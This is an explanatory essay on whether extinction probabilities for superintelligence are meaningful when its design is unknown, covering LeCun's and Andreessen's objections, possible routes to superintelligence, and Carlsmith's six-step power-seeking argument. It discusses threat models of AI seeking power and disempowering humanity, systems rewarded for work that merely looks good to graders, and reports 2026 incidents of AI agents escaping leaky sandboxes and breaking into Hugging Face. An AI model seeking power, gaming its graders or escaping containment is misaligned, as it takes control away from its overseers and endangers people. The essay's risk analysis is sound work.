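# Does not knowing how superintelligence will be built make extinction probabilities unfalsifiable?

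## The objection and the four claims inside it

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to, and some of their leaders think the attempt could end in human extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement saying that lowering that risk should be a global priority. About 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to JoongAng Ilbo's *AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다* (2023).

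People who worry that AI could cause human extinction often state a probability that it will. This extinction probability is informally called "p(doom)", but many people also use that term to cover futures where humanity survives but permanently loses control, so two people who quote a p(doom) may mean different events.

An overall estimate gives the chance of extinction by some date, such as 2100. A conditional estimate gives the chance of extinction given that somebody builds a superintelligence. Leaving aside the ways in which lesser AI might kill everyone, the two are related by multiplication:

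chance of extinction by 2100 = chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2100 × chance that extinction follows by 2100 if they do

Two people can give the same probability of extinction while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is to arrive and how dangerous it would be. Someone who thinks it has a 20% chance of arriving by then, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, puts the probability of extinction at 10%. So does someone who is certain it will arrive by then but gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone.

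People's stated probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred or more. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) cites a late-2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with training and a strong record in forecasting, gave 0.38%. *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* (Shapira) lists a p(doom) of 10% for the AI entrepreneur Craig Kaplan and 0.1% for the economist Noah Smith.

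### "The sex of angels"

Some researchers and investors reply that no such number can mean much yet, because nobody knows how a superintelligence will work. The best-known of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025.

In the spring of 2023, LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, and with the physicist Max Tegmark. The comments under *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* quote LeCun's reply to Tegmark: "until we have a semi credible design, we are discussing the sex of angels". The sex of angels is a proverbial example of a dispute that nothing could settle. LeCun added that, at worst, engineers would fail to find a way to make such systems safe and would then not deploy them.

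He gave the BBC a more concrete version that June, as TechSpot reported. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets very safe, he said, and with AI, "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it." In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, from the same year, he described AI safety as a hard engineering problem that nobody had started on because nobody had "a good design for a superintelligent AI system". In another interview from his Meta years, quoted in CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*, he called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until somebody has a design that can learn as well as a cat.

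LeCun draws two conclusions from the turbojet, and they need different support. The first is that nobody in 1930 could have said how to make a jet engine safe, because the answer depended on the engineering details of a machine that did not exist. That seems right. The second is that AI will turn out safe as well, and for this he relies on the later history of jets, which nobody in 1930 had. Someone reasoning only from the first conclusion would have had no basis for predicting whether jets would turn out safe. He is also inferring from a past case to a new one, which is odd alongside the view that there is nothing yet to reason from. TIME's editors attached a note to his comparison, pointing out that aviation reached its present safety by trial and error, and that thousands of passengers died in the process.

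Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has a different complaint. In an essay published on the firm's site on 6 June 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*), he calls the fear of extinction "non-scientific" and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" To falsify a claim is to make an observation that contradicts it. He also asks how anyone would know that a danger zone was near, and says the only answer he tends to get is that he cannot prove it won't happen.

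Andreessen's demand doesn't depend on the design being unknown. Even with a complete blueprint, he could still ask which observation would count against the claim that the machine will kill everyone. A blueprint would make that question easier to answer, because engineers could build small versions and test them, but his demand is separate from LeCun's.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, has a related objection to the term "superintelligence". In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, a 4 October 2026 interview with Cerf (2026), he called it "a science-fiction term". He doesn't object to people discussing superintelligence as science fiction, but he thinks it is very harmful as the dominant way of talking about AI.

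### Four claims

The objection makes four claims, each presented as following from the one before: nobody knows how superintelligence will work, so the extinction probabilities are made up, so nobody can show them to be wrong, so there is no need to worry.

1. Unknown design: nobody knows what design the first superintelligence will have.
2. No basis: extinction probabilities therefore rest on nothing that should persuade anyone.
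3. No refutation: nothing that anyone could observe would therefore show such a probability to be wrong.
4. Low risk: the danger is therefore small, or people may ignore it.

Each "therefore" can fail. Suppose a hiker finds a mushroom she can't identify. If she has a survey showing that one in twenty species in that forest is poisonous, she has a basis for a number without knowing what the mushroom is. Now suppose she has no survey and says "30%" on a hunch, for this mushroom and for a hundred other strange ones. Her hunches have no basis, but if a laboratory finds that only two of the mushrooms are poisonous, it has shown that her estimates were far too high. Finally, suppose there is only one mushroom and no laboratory, and she eats it alone. If it kills her, she can't check her forecast, and if she survives, that is compatible with 30% too. Nobody can refute her number, but this doesn't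 change whether the mushroom is poisonous.

So it matters who asserts what, and most people in the dispute hold only some of the four.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argues that there is no reliable basis for an estimate because we don't know what future AI will look like. Titotal notes that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that number would describe current AI, and there is "massive uncertainty" about where the technology will be in a few decades. This objection applies to confident optimists as much as to confident pessimists.

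Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in an essay published around the end of July 2024 that extinction forecasts have no basis and that nothing could refute them. They say forecasters have neither comparable past cases nor a theory to work from, and that the forecasts are "impossible to evaluate". They limit this conclusion to public policy. They don't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise and think they may help companies, but they argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification it can explain. They also say that their objection is empirical and that better evidence could in theory overturn it. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied soon afterwards that probabilities remain a useful complement to scenario planning and other policy tools.

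Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that even the superforecasters' numbers may be vast overestimates, but they add that "we just can't know for sure". They want governments to adopt measures that would help even if the risk were negligible, and governments can follow that advice without any view on the size of the risk. They also tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader objects in the comments that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident about what would raise it. That seems fair, though the essay defers its argument on restrictions to a later instalment. Their other reason for rejecting restrictions is stronger. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, and a person could accept that rule while thinking the danger considerable.

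Andreessen asserts both that nobody can refute the fear and that the risk is low, but he doesn't derive the second claim from the first. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code, that it never went through the evolutionary struggle that gave animals their drives, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This is nearly the opposite of claiming not to know how future systems will be designed, since he is confident about what all of them will lack. His view seems much the same three years later. In a June 2026 conversation, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he traced many common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity.

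LeCun concludes that the risk is low, and he gives reasons beyond our not knowing how superintelligence will be built. In TIME he proposed hard-wiring objectives into a system so that its design prevents it from producing any output that breaks its guardrails, and he compared writing those guardrails to writing laws for people. He also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. His example was orangutans, which are clever but, on his account, have no interest in ruling anyone because they are not a social species. On Twitter he wrote that machines bent on taking over would have to be "specifically designed to do so".

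These are real arguments, but they are in tension with LeCun's "sex of angels" comparison, because they describe how a superintelligence will work and he says that nobody has a good design for one. If the design is too unknown to support a high probability of disaster, it is hard to see how anyone could know enough about it to promise that the guardrails will hold. LeCun could answer that he is describing the design he would choose. In that case, the low risk depends on every other developer either choosing something as safe or holding back when they can't.

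A commenter on the Twitter transcript saw the crux as the difference between "there is no threat" and "we will see the threat and stop." LeCun's remark that people simply won't deploy an unsafe system fits the second position. On that reading, he and his critics disagree about how much warning people will get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. Another commenter reported that LeCun, when asked, had said he shared the views of Hinton and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, neither of whom put the threat at zero. That report is second-hand, but it suggests that in 2023 he meant a very small chance rather than a logical impossibility.

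According to TechSpot, he told the BBC there was no question that computers would become more intelligent than humans, possibly decades from now. So over a long enough period, his low overall estimate must come from a low conditional probability of extinction if superintelligence is built, rather than from doubt that it will arrive. Knowing the design would help most in estimating that conditional probability.

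### Whether LeCun has changed his position

LeCun's conclusion has not changed in ten years. In a Facebook post that he tagged as not really serious, he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and said that it would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, 2016). On 19 May 2023 he told JoongAng Ilbo that he had never believed, even for one second, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He rejected the existential scenarios again at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026).

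In an interview of 1 October 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the article, the headline's "zero concerns" refers to that year's incidents of AI agents running out of control, including the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LeCun calls these incidents "totally preventable" and blames them on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents.

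LeCun's reasons have changed more than his conclusion. In 2023 he stressed that nobody had a design. He now chairs AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop a rival to language models, and in Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) he hopes its approach may lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". His role there gives him a commercial interest in the argument. By his own test, the debate should also be less empty now, because he believes he has the start of a credible design.

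LeCun has also changed how he uses the jet analogy. He earlier said that nobody in 1930 could yet have discussed how safe a jet would be, but he now compares the safety of jets with that of AI. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that progress comes too gradually, across too many fields, for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly.

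### The opposite inference

LeCun's opponents mostly accept that the design is unknown, but they don't find this reassuring. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized their case on the podcast Clearer Thinking by saying that if powerful systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Soares doesn't specify an architecture there, so the argument's defenders think it holds even if the design is unknown. This is disputed, because the argument assumes that the systems will be indifferent to people and strong enough for that to matter. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten argues more modestly that people can't know where in the range of possible minds the first human-level AI will fall, or how deadly that mind would be. It might be worse than Hitler or safer than the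 average grandmother. The commenter thinks this ignorance is a large part of why building such a system is risky, and one reason the risk is hard to estimate.

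## What is known about how the first superintelligence would be built

LeCun is right that nobody has a blueprint for a superintelligence. But several companies have working systems that they hope to turn into one, and researchers largely agree on how they might do it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, examines how developers could get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about the human level, to superintelligence. It describes the likely architecture of AGI as "more concrete than ever (but not certain)".

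Genewein and colleagues describe four routes beyond AGI: making current systems bigger, inventing a different kind of system, combining many AI agents, and having AI improve AI. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes the literature as converging on the same four, but that literature includes Genewein and colleagues' report, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. Developers can follow several routes at once, and progress on one may speed up the others.

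Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as more capable than a large organization of people. A system could fall short of that and still beat any single person at nearly every cognitive task. The first system to meet this lower standard may therefore arrive sooner, and look more like today's AI, than the one they describe.

### Scaled-up language models

On this route, developers would scale up their current methods. They first train a large neural network on an enormous body of human writing to predict the next piece of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Finally, they let the model reason at length before it answers and give it tools such as web search. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have recently begun to use as much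 computing power as the first, or more.

Here forecasters at least have trends to extend. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, the computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplying these gives the yearly growth in "effective compute":

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to 10, so three more years of the same trends would give developers the equivalent of a thousand times today's computing power. It is much less clear how much this would improve AI systems. Researchers can fit curves to the performance of past models and predict benchmark scores over a limited range, but they don't know whether further gains will be steady or uneven, or when the gains will stop.

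There is also a theoretical argument that this route has no hard limit. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives exponentially more weight to the simpler ones. It updates those weights as observations come in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. On average across all the environments, using the starting weights, no other agent earns more reward. No computer can run AIXI, but prediction could in principle account for most of its computation, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict internet text is a crude approximation of the predictor it needs. Adding planning might then produce a general agent. They call this argument neither complete nor conclusive, and they compare AIXI to thermodynamics, since no one could learn how to build a combustion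 engine from thermodynamics alone.

The heads of the leading laboratories have been the route's most prominent backers. In early 2025 Sam Altman wrote that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Fortune (2025) noted that such predictions help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into hardware. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use the label "scaling maximalists" for people who expect current architectures, plus AI-assisted research, to produce AGI by the early 2030s. (Language models did most of the drafting of that RAND report, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it.)

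Today's models can't keep learning after training, and they struggle with very long contexts and robust planning. Developers may also run short of good human-written text later this decade, though they can partly replace it with data that models generate through simulation and trial and error.

A deeper worry is that today's models may recombine human ideas very quickly without being able to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this limit the "abstraction barrier". They think a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. Nobody has run that experiment. No single person of Newton's day would have reached relativity either. It took a whole society centuries, so Genewein and colleagues allow that many such models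 together might get past the barrier even if one could not.

### What 76% of researchers doubted

People who doubt this route often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents, according to AAAI (2025). About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. But respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 31% chose embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body), and 36% chose the theme of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which warns about self-selection bias. If between 31% and 55% chose the AGI theme, the 76% would represent about 110 to 200 people.

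Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* nonetheless reported the figure as 76% of all 475 researchers, and as a judgment on large language models. The question covered all current approaches, but it asked only about scaling them up, whereas the headline's "dead end" would also rule out improving them.

According to The Decoder's summary, the AAAI panel's list of shortcomings included long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events and causal reasoning. More than a year later, Genewein and colleagues give a similar list and report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach won't reach AGI without additions. So the survey respondents' view still has plenty of support, including inside a leading laboratory.

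Yet the systems with those shortcomings have done far more than many people expected. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and ported a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. Another run found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. Some of these reports come from the companies that sell the models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task AI agents can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human professional. According to Sarma and colleagues, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and later data suggest the doubling may have sped up.

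These results don't refute the 76%, since the laboratories have done more than scale up the methods of early 2025. But they make the survey a poor reason to expect the first superintelligence to be built without a language model, since a respondent could have doubted that scaling was enough and still expected it to contain one.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun would rather replace the language model. At Columbia University in October 2024, he called predicting the next word from the preceding text "kind of a hack" (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). He said existing systems understand the world less well than a housecat does. They can pass the bar exam, but engineers still haven't built a car that can drive itself everywhere, even though a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

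Yann LeCun thinks that language models lack a world model, a component that predicts the results of a series of actions. A system with one could compare plans before acting. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part, he added that a system would need persistent memory and the ability to plan and reason. He also wanted it to be safe by design, whereas developers try to make language models safe by fine-tuning them.

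His proposed design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. While a language model generates the next word, a JEPA learns abstract summaries of what it observes and predicts how they will change. In June 2025 researchers published V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a version of it on less than 62 hours of robot footage and used it to control robot arms in two laboratories. The arms could pick up and place objects, although the researchers had collected no data in those laboratories and had not trained the system on that task.

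That is an impressive use of 62 hours of footage, and it supports LeCun's claim that a machine can learn things from watching the world that are hard to learn from text. It is still a long way from human-level intelligence. LeCun has said that reaching that level will take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

LeCun's argument seems stronger for robots than for software. A system doesn't need to be able to drive a car to write proofs or run AI experiments, and those two abilities would matter most if AI came to design its successors.

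World models may also be added to language models. Genewein and colleagues list robust internal world models among the features researchers are trying to give current systems. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026), a review of AI agents for research, treats existing world models such as Genie 3 as an extension of language models. Even V-JEPA 2 needed a language model to answer questions about videos. LeCun could be right that world models are missing but wrong that developers must abandon language models to get them.

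### Many agents at once

Developers might also reach superintelligence without making any single system much smarter. Once they had one human-level AI, they could run millions of copies, each working far faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this wouldn't be superintelligence. Such a collective could avoid some of the friction in human organizations, since an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly. *Deep Research of Deep Research* gives the agent swarms OpenClaw and Manus as early examples of such collectives.

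It is an open question whether copies of one model can achieve much more than a single copy could with more time. Human organizations benefit from specialists who know different things. According to Genewein and colleagues, agents in today's groups often specialize only superficially, and the gains often come from working in parallel. Copies of the same model may also share blind spots.

If this route worked, the superintelligence might have no overall design. Genewein and colleagues describe how superintelligence could emerge from a fast-moving economy of AI agents that trade with each other. An engineer could understand every agent and still fail to predict what the economy as a whole would do.

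### Copying the brain

Some researchers take ideas from biology. *Deep Research of Deep Research* lists brain-like models, brain-like hardware, and direct links between brains and computers among the directions toward AGI. Genewein and colleagues mention "spiking" neurons, which communicate in pulses as biological neurons do, as one possible source of a large gain in energy or data efficiency. They present this as speculation and think that predicting a true paradigm change is nearly impossible.

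Other researchers think that intelligence needs a body. In the AAAI survey, 75% of those who answered the questions on embodied AI agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but only 35% thought artificial evolution was a promising way to achieve it.

Whole brain emulation would reproduce a particular human brain in software. It appeals to people worried about alien minds because the result should think like a person. But Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude depending on what people measure. Genewein and colleagues list uploading a human brain among the things that even a superintelligence might not be able to do, so it would be surprising if people did it before superintelligence exists.

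### A successor that AI designs

The last route could incorporate all the others. Developers would build an AI that is good at AI research, and that AI would help build a better one, which would help build the next. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways this could happen. AI could write better code and designs for its successors, produce proofs, tools and worked solutions for the next model to learn from, or work in groups of agents that divide up tasks more efficiently and use what they save to make further improvements. Weak forms of this already exist. AI systems write research code, tune training settings and help design chips, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found faster ways of multiplying matrices, an operation neural networks rely on heavily.

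The case for a rapid speed-up rests on how cheaply a company could add AI researchers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes years. If effective compute grew tenfold a year and AI could do the work, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers after a little over a year. Part of that tenfold growth comes from higher spending, though. With constant spending, growth would be 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase would take nearly two years, which is still very fast.

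MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect less of a speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. They also estimate that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than total human cognitive labour, but this figure compares growth rates and doesn't measure how close AI is to doing research unaided.

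AI research depends on experiments, so even very fast AI researchers would have to wait for large training runs to finish and for factories to make new chips. They would also need a way to tell whether a new system was really better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and they think self-improvement may stall or go wrong if nobody solves it. They say they don't know whether self-improvement would accelerate explosively, die out or fall somewhere in between, because there is no historical case on which to base a forecast.

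Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They think that if AI substantially automated more than half of this research, people would have to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. Anthropic now has an index of automated research, though it depends on what the company decides to count. OpenAI has set itself a target of March 2028, which shows only what it is aiming for. Sarma and colleagues still think the laboratories are in the best position to track automation, since outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs. But they warn that competition gives each laboratory a reason not to share what it finds.

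Automated research affects LeCun's premise in two opposite ways. First, it makes today's methods a likely starting point, because the systems that now help with AI research are mostly language models with tools. Researchers can study these systems as probable predecessors of the first fully automated researcher to learn how it will work.

Automating AI research also makes it harder to know what the first superintelligence would be like. The automated researcher could change its successor's architecture, training data and training method, and that successor could change them again. AI can rewrite its own code far faster than evolution could change human genes. After several rounds, the first superintelligence might have little in common with a language model, and the systems that would choose its final design do not exist yet. Even people who understood the first automated researcher well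 could therefore know very little about the first superintelligence.

### Which unknowns matter most

Not every unknown matters equally to an estimate of danger. The chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence is an average over the possible routes:

chance of extinction = sum over routes of (chance of the route × chance of extinction on that route)

Suppose, for illustration, that developers are equally likely to take either of two routes, with a 5% chance of extinction on one and 40% on the other. The overall estimate is 22.5%, and learning which route they will take would move it by 17.5 points. If the two chances were 20% and 25%, the estimate would still be 22.5%, but learning the route would move it by only 2.5 points. Other unknowns can be tested the same way, by asking how far the estimate would move if someone found out the answer.

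By that test, the training signal probably matters most, because what developers reward shapes what a system tries to do. Two systems with identical architectures could behave very differently if one were rewarded for honest work and the other for work that merely looked good to its graders. A developer can check whether a piece of code runs, but checking a research plan that no human fully understands is much harder. Genewein and colleagues describe it as an open problem to provide feedback that is general, works above the human level and ensures safety.

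Safeguards matter almost as much as the training signal, and might matter more. If developers could reliably detect a system's bad intentions and contain it, a flawed training signal would be much less dangerous. LeCun's optimism depends heavily on guardrails of this kind. Learning whether they work on systems smarter than their builders should greatly change an estimate of extinction risk.

The sooner superintelligence follows human-level AI, the fewer chances people get to correct a mistake. If the transition takes decades, developers can find and fix faults in many intermediate systems, but if it takes months, they may have to rely on whatever safeguards they already have.

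Who builds the first superintelligence matters mostly because it affects the other unknowns, such as the training signal, the safeguards and the pace. For example, a cautious company might test for longer than a reckless one, which might skip the tests. Someone who already knew those details would learn little more from the company's name, except perhaps how it planned to use the system.

Architecture is the hardest factor to rank. It affects how easily engineers can inspect a system's plans and how quickly anyone can improve the system. If most of the danger comes from a system's aims, and developers could give similar aims to very different machines, not knowing the architecture should add little uncertainty to an extinction estimate. LeCun would presumably rank architecture first, because his plan for safety depends on it. If he is right, learning which architecture developers will use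 could greatly raise or lower the estimate.

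## How extinction probabilities are produced when the design is unknown

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have only three ways to convince a skeptic of a probability. They can count how often similar things have happened (induction), calculate the chance from a theory of how the thing works (deduction), or ask people to trust their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction from AI. In practice forecasters mix the methods, and not knowing the design weakens some parts of a forecast much more than others.

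### Counting past cases

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are its reference class, the set of past cases whose frequency is used to estimate the chance of a new one. The insurer has to choose that class, which could be everyone in the driver's city or only people with the same car. The choice matters little for car accidents, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest it might change the estimate by 20%. They say human extinction from AI has no usable reference class because nothing like it has ever happened, though they accept that this is a matter of degree.

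In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years. He based the estimate on frequencies from several kinds of past event that the arrival of such AI might resemble.

| What superhuman AI might resemble | What he counted | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly capable species | Other species that die out after it arrives | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
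| A threatening invention | Extinctions from earlier inventions (none so far) | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| A consumer product | Products with a serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Today's AI systems | Serious incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity | Estimated chance of extinction from asteroids, bioterrorism and the like | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

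His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets these classes, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He offers these as starting points that people should then adjust. He also estimates that AI would come to control 5% to 60% of humanity's resources. The same method therefore makes a large loss of control look much more likely than extinction, which matters when people use one "p(doom)" for both.

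The estimate in the species row depends heavily on which species count as clever newcomers, even when the evidence about extinct animals stays the same. About half of the world's megafauna (large animal) species died out shortly after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% chance of extinction for a species that meets a much cleverer newcomer. But humans are only one of eight living great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have not driven anything extinct. Dividing by eight gives 6%. If all 450 or so primate species count as clever newcomers, the figure falls to 0.1%.

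For inventions, he needs a formula that gives a sensible answer when the thing he is counting has never happened. He starts from a standard statistical assumption about the unknown rate, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, and updates it on the record. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Counting seven harmless inventions gives about 6%, and counting eighty gives about 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. So the estimate depends on how many past inventions someone thinks looked threatening at the time, which he admits is subjective. He also says it depends heavily on the starting assumption.

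Not knowing the design matters here because a reference class is useful only to the extent that it resembles the new case. If a company trains the first superintelligence much as it trains today's chatbots and sells it to customers, product defects and past AI incidents seem at least somewhat relevant. If the first superintelligence comes out of many rounds of AI redesigning AI, it may have more in common with a new species. Freitas-Groff gives the species class the most weight. He thinks the resulting estimate might be too low, because absolute intelligence should matter as well as relative intelligence, or too high, because people may get to design the superintelligence. People can choose whichever class suits them, but anyone who wants a high probability from this method has to rely on the species class.

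Even a large and relevant reference class can give unreliable estimates for extreme events. titotal describes a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of deaths follows a neat statistical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists wipe out humanity in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and would have to hold over seven more. A slight bend in the curve could make the result a thousand times smaller.

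Extinction risk is easier to estimate for asteroids because the estimate can combine past cases with a theory. Researchers have observed thousands of small impacts, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that physics lets scientists extrapolate from these to large impacts that nobody has seen.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate pure deduction with a story in which Sherlock Holmes says his chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be that precise because he knows the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the only thing he doesn't know is which bust contains it.

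Nobody has a theory of AI that is anywhere near as complete. What forecasters can do is break the path to disaster into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply. The best-known attempt is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2070, which for him includes humanity permanently losing control without dying out. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

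1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power like this, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
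5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. The original 5% allows for the possibility that nobody can build the AI systems he describes by 2070. Assuming that building them does become feasible by then raises the 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 to about 8%.

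Carlsmith doesn't specify an architecture in any of the six steps. He defines the dangerous systems by what they can do, so a language model, a group of agents or an emulated brain would all qualify if they had the right abilities. He can therefore state the argument without knowing the design.

Carlsmith can't assign the probabilities so easily without assumptions about design. He explains the third step partly by how machine learning works today. Developers search for a system that scores well on some measure of its behavior, and they don't directly control or understand what it is aiming at. Someone who expected developers to use LeCun's proposed architecture, which has objectives built in, might give that step a much lower probability. The probability of Carlsmith's second step also depends on design. It is below 100% mainly because companies might get the work done with collections of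 specialized systems that don't together amount to a planner.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate is unstable. When he put low and high values into every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. An argument of this kind shows where a number came from, but the inputs are still one person's judgment.

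Splitting a risk into steps may also make the estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by giving him a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent. Surviving the early stages is evidence that a candidate is strong, so his chance of surviving each later one should be above 50%. Similarly, if AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, that would be a reason to doubt that people could stop them.

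In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli objects to Carlsmith's framing. Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe to occur, while Eli would ask what has to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This choice can change the estimate a lot. If lasting safety required three things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, humanity would have only a 51% chance of reaching it. Similarly, a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster, which seemed very high to the commenter.

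Carlsmith answers that the alternatives have problems too. Someone who just names an overall figure can easily forget how many things must be true for it to be right. He also restated his six-step argument in three steps, and again in terms of avoiding disaster, and got about 5% each time. But he doesn't think this is much of a check, because by then he was used to his own numbers.

### Why the mean and the median part company

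Carlsmith multiplied a single probability for each step. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, argues that this hides important uncertainty about each step. The essay surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, asking for probabilities at each step of a modified version of Carlsmith's argument. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity, given that somebody builds AGI.

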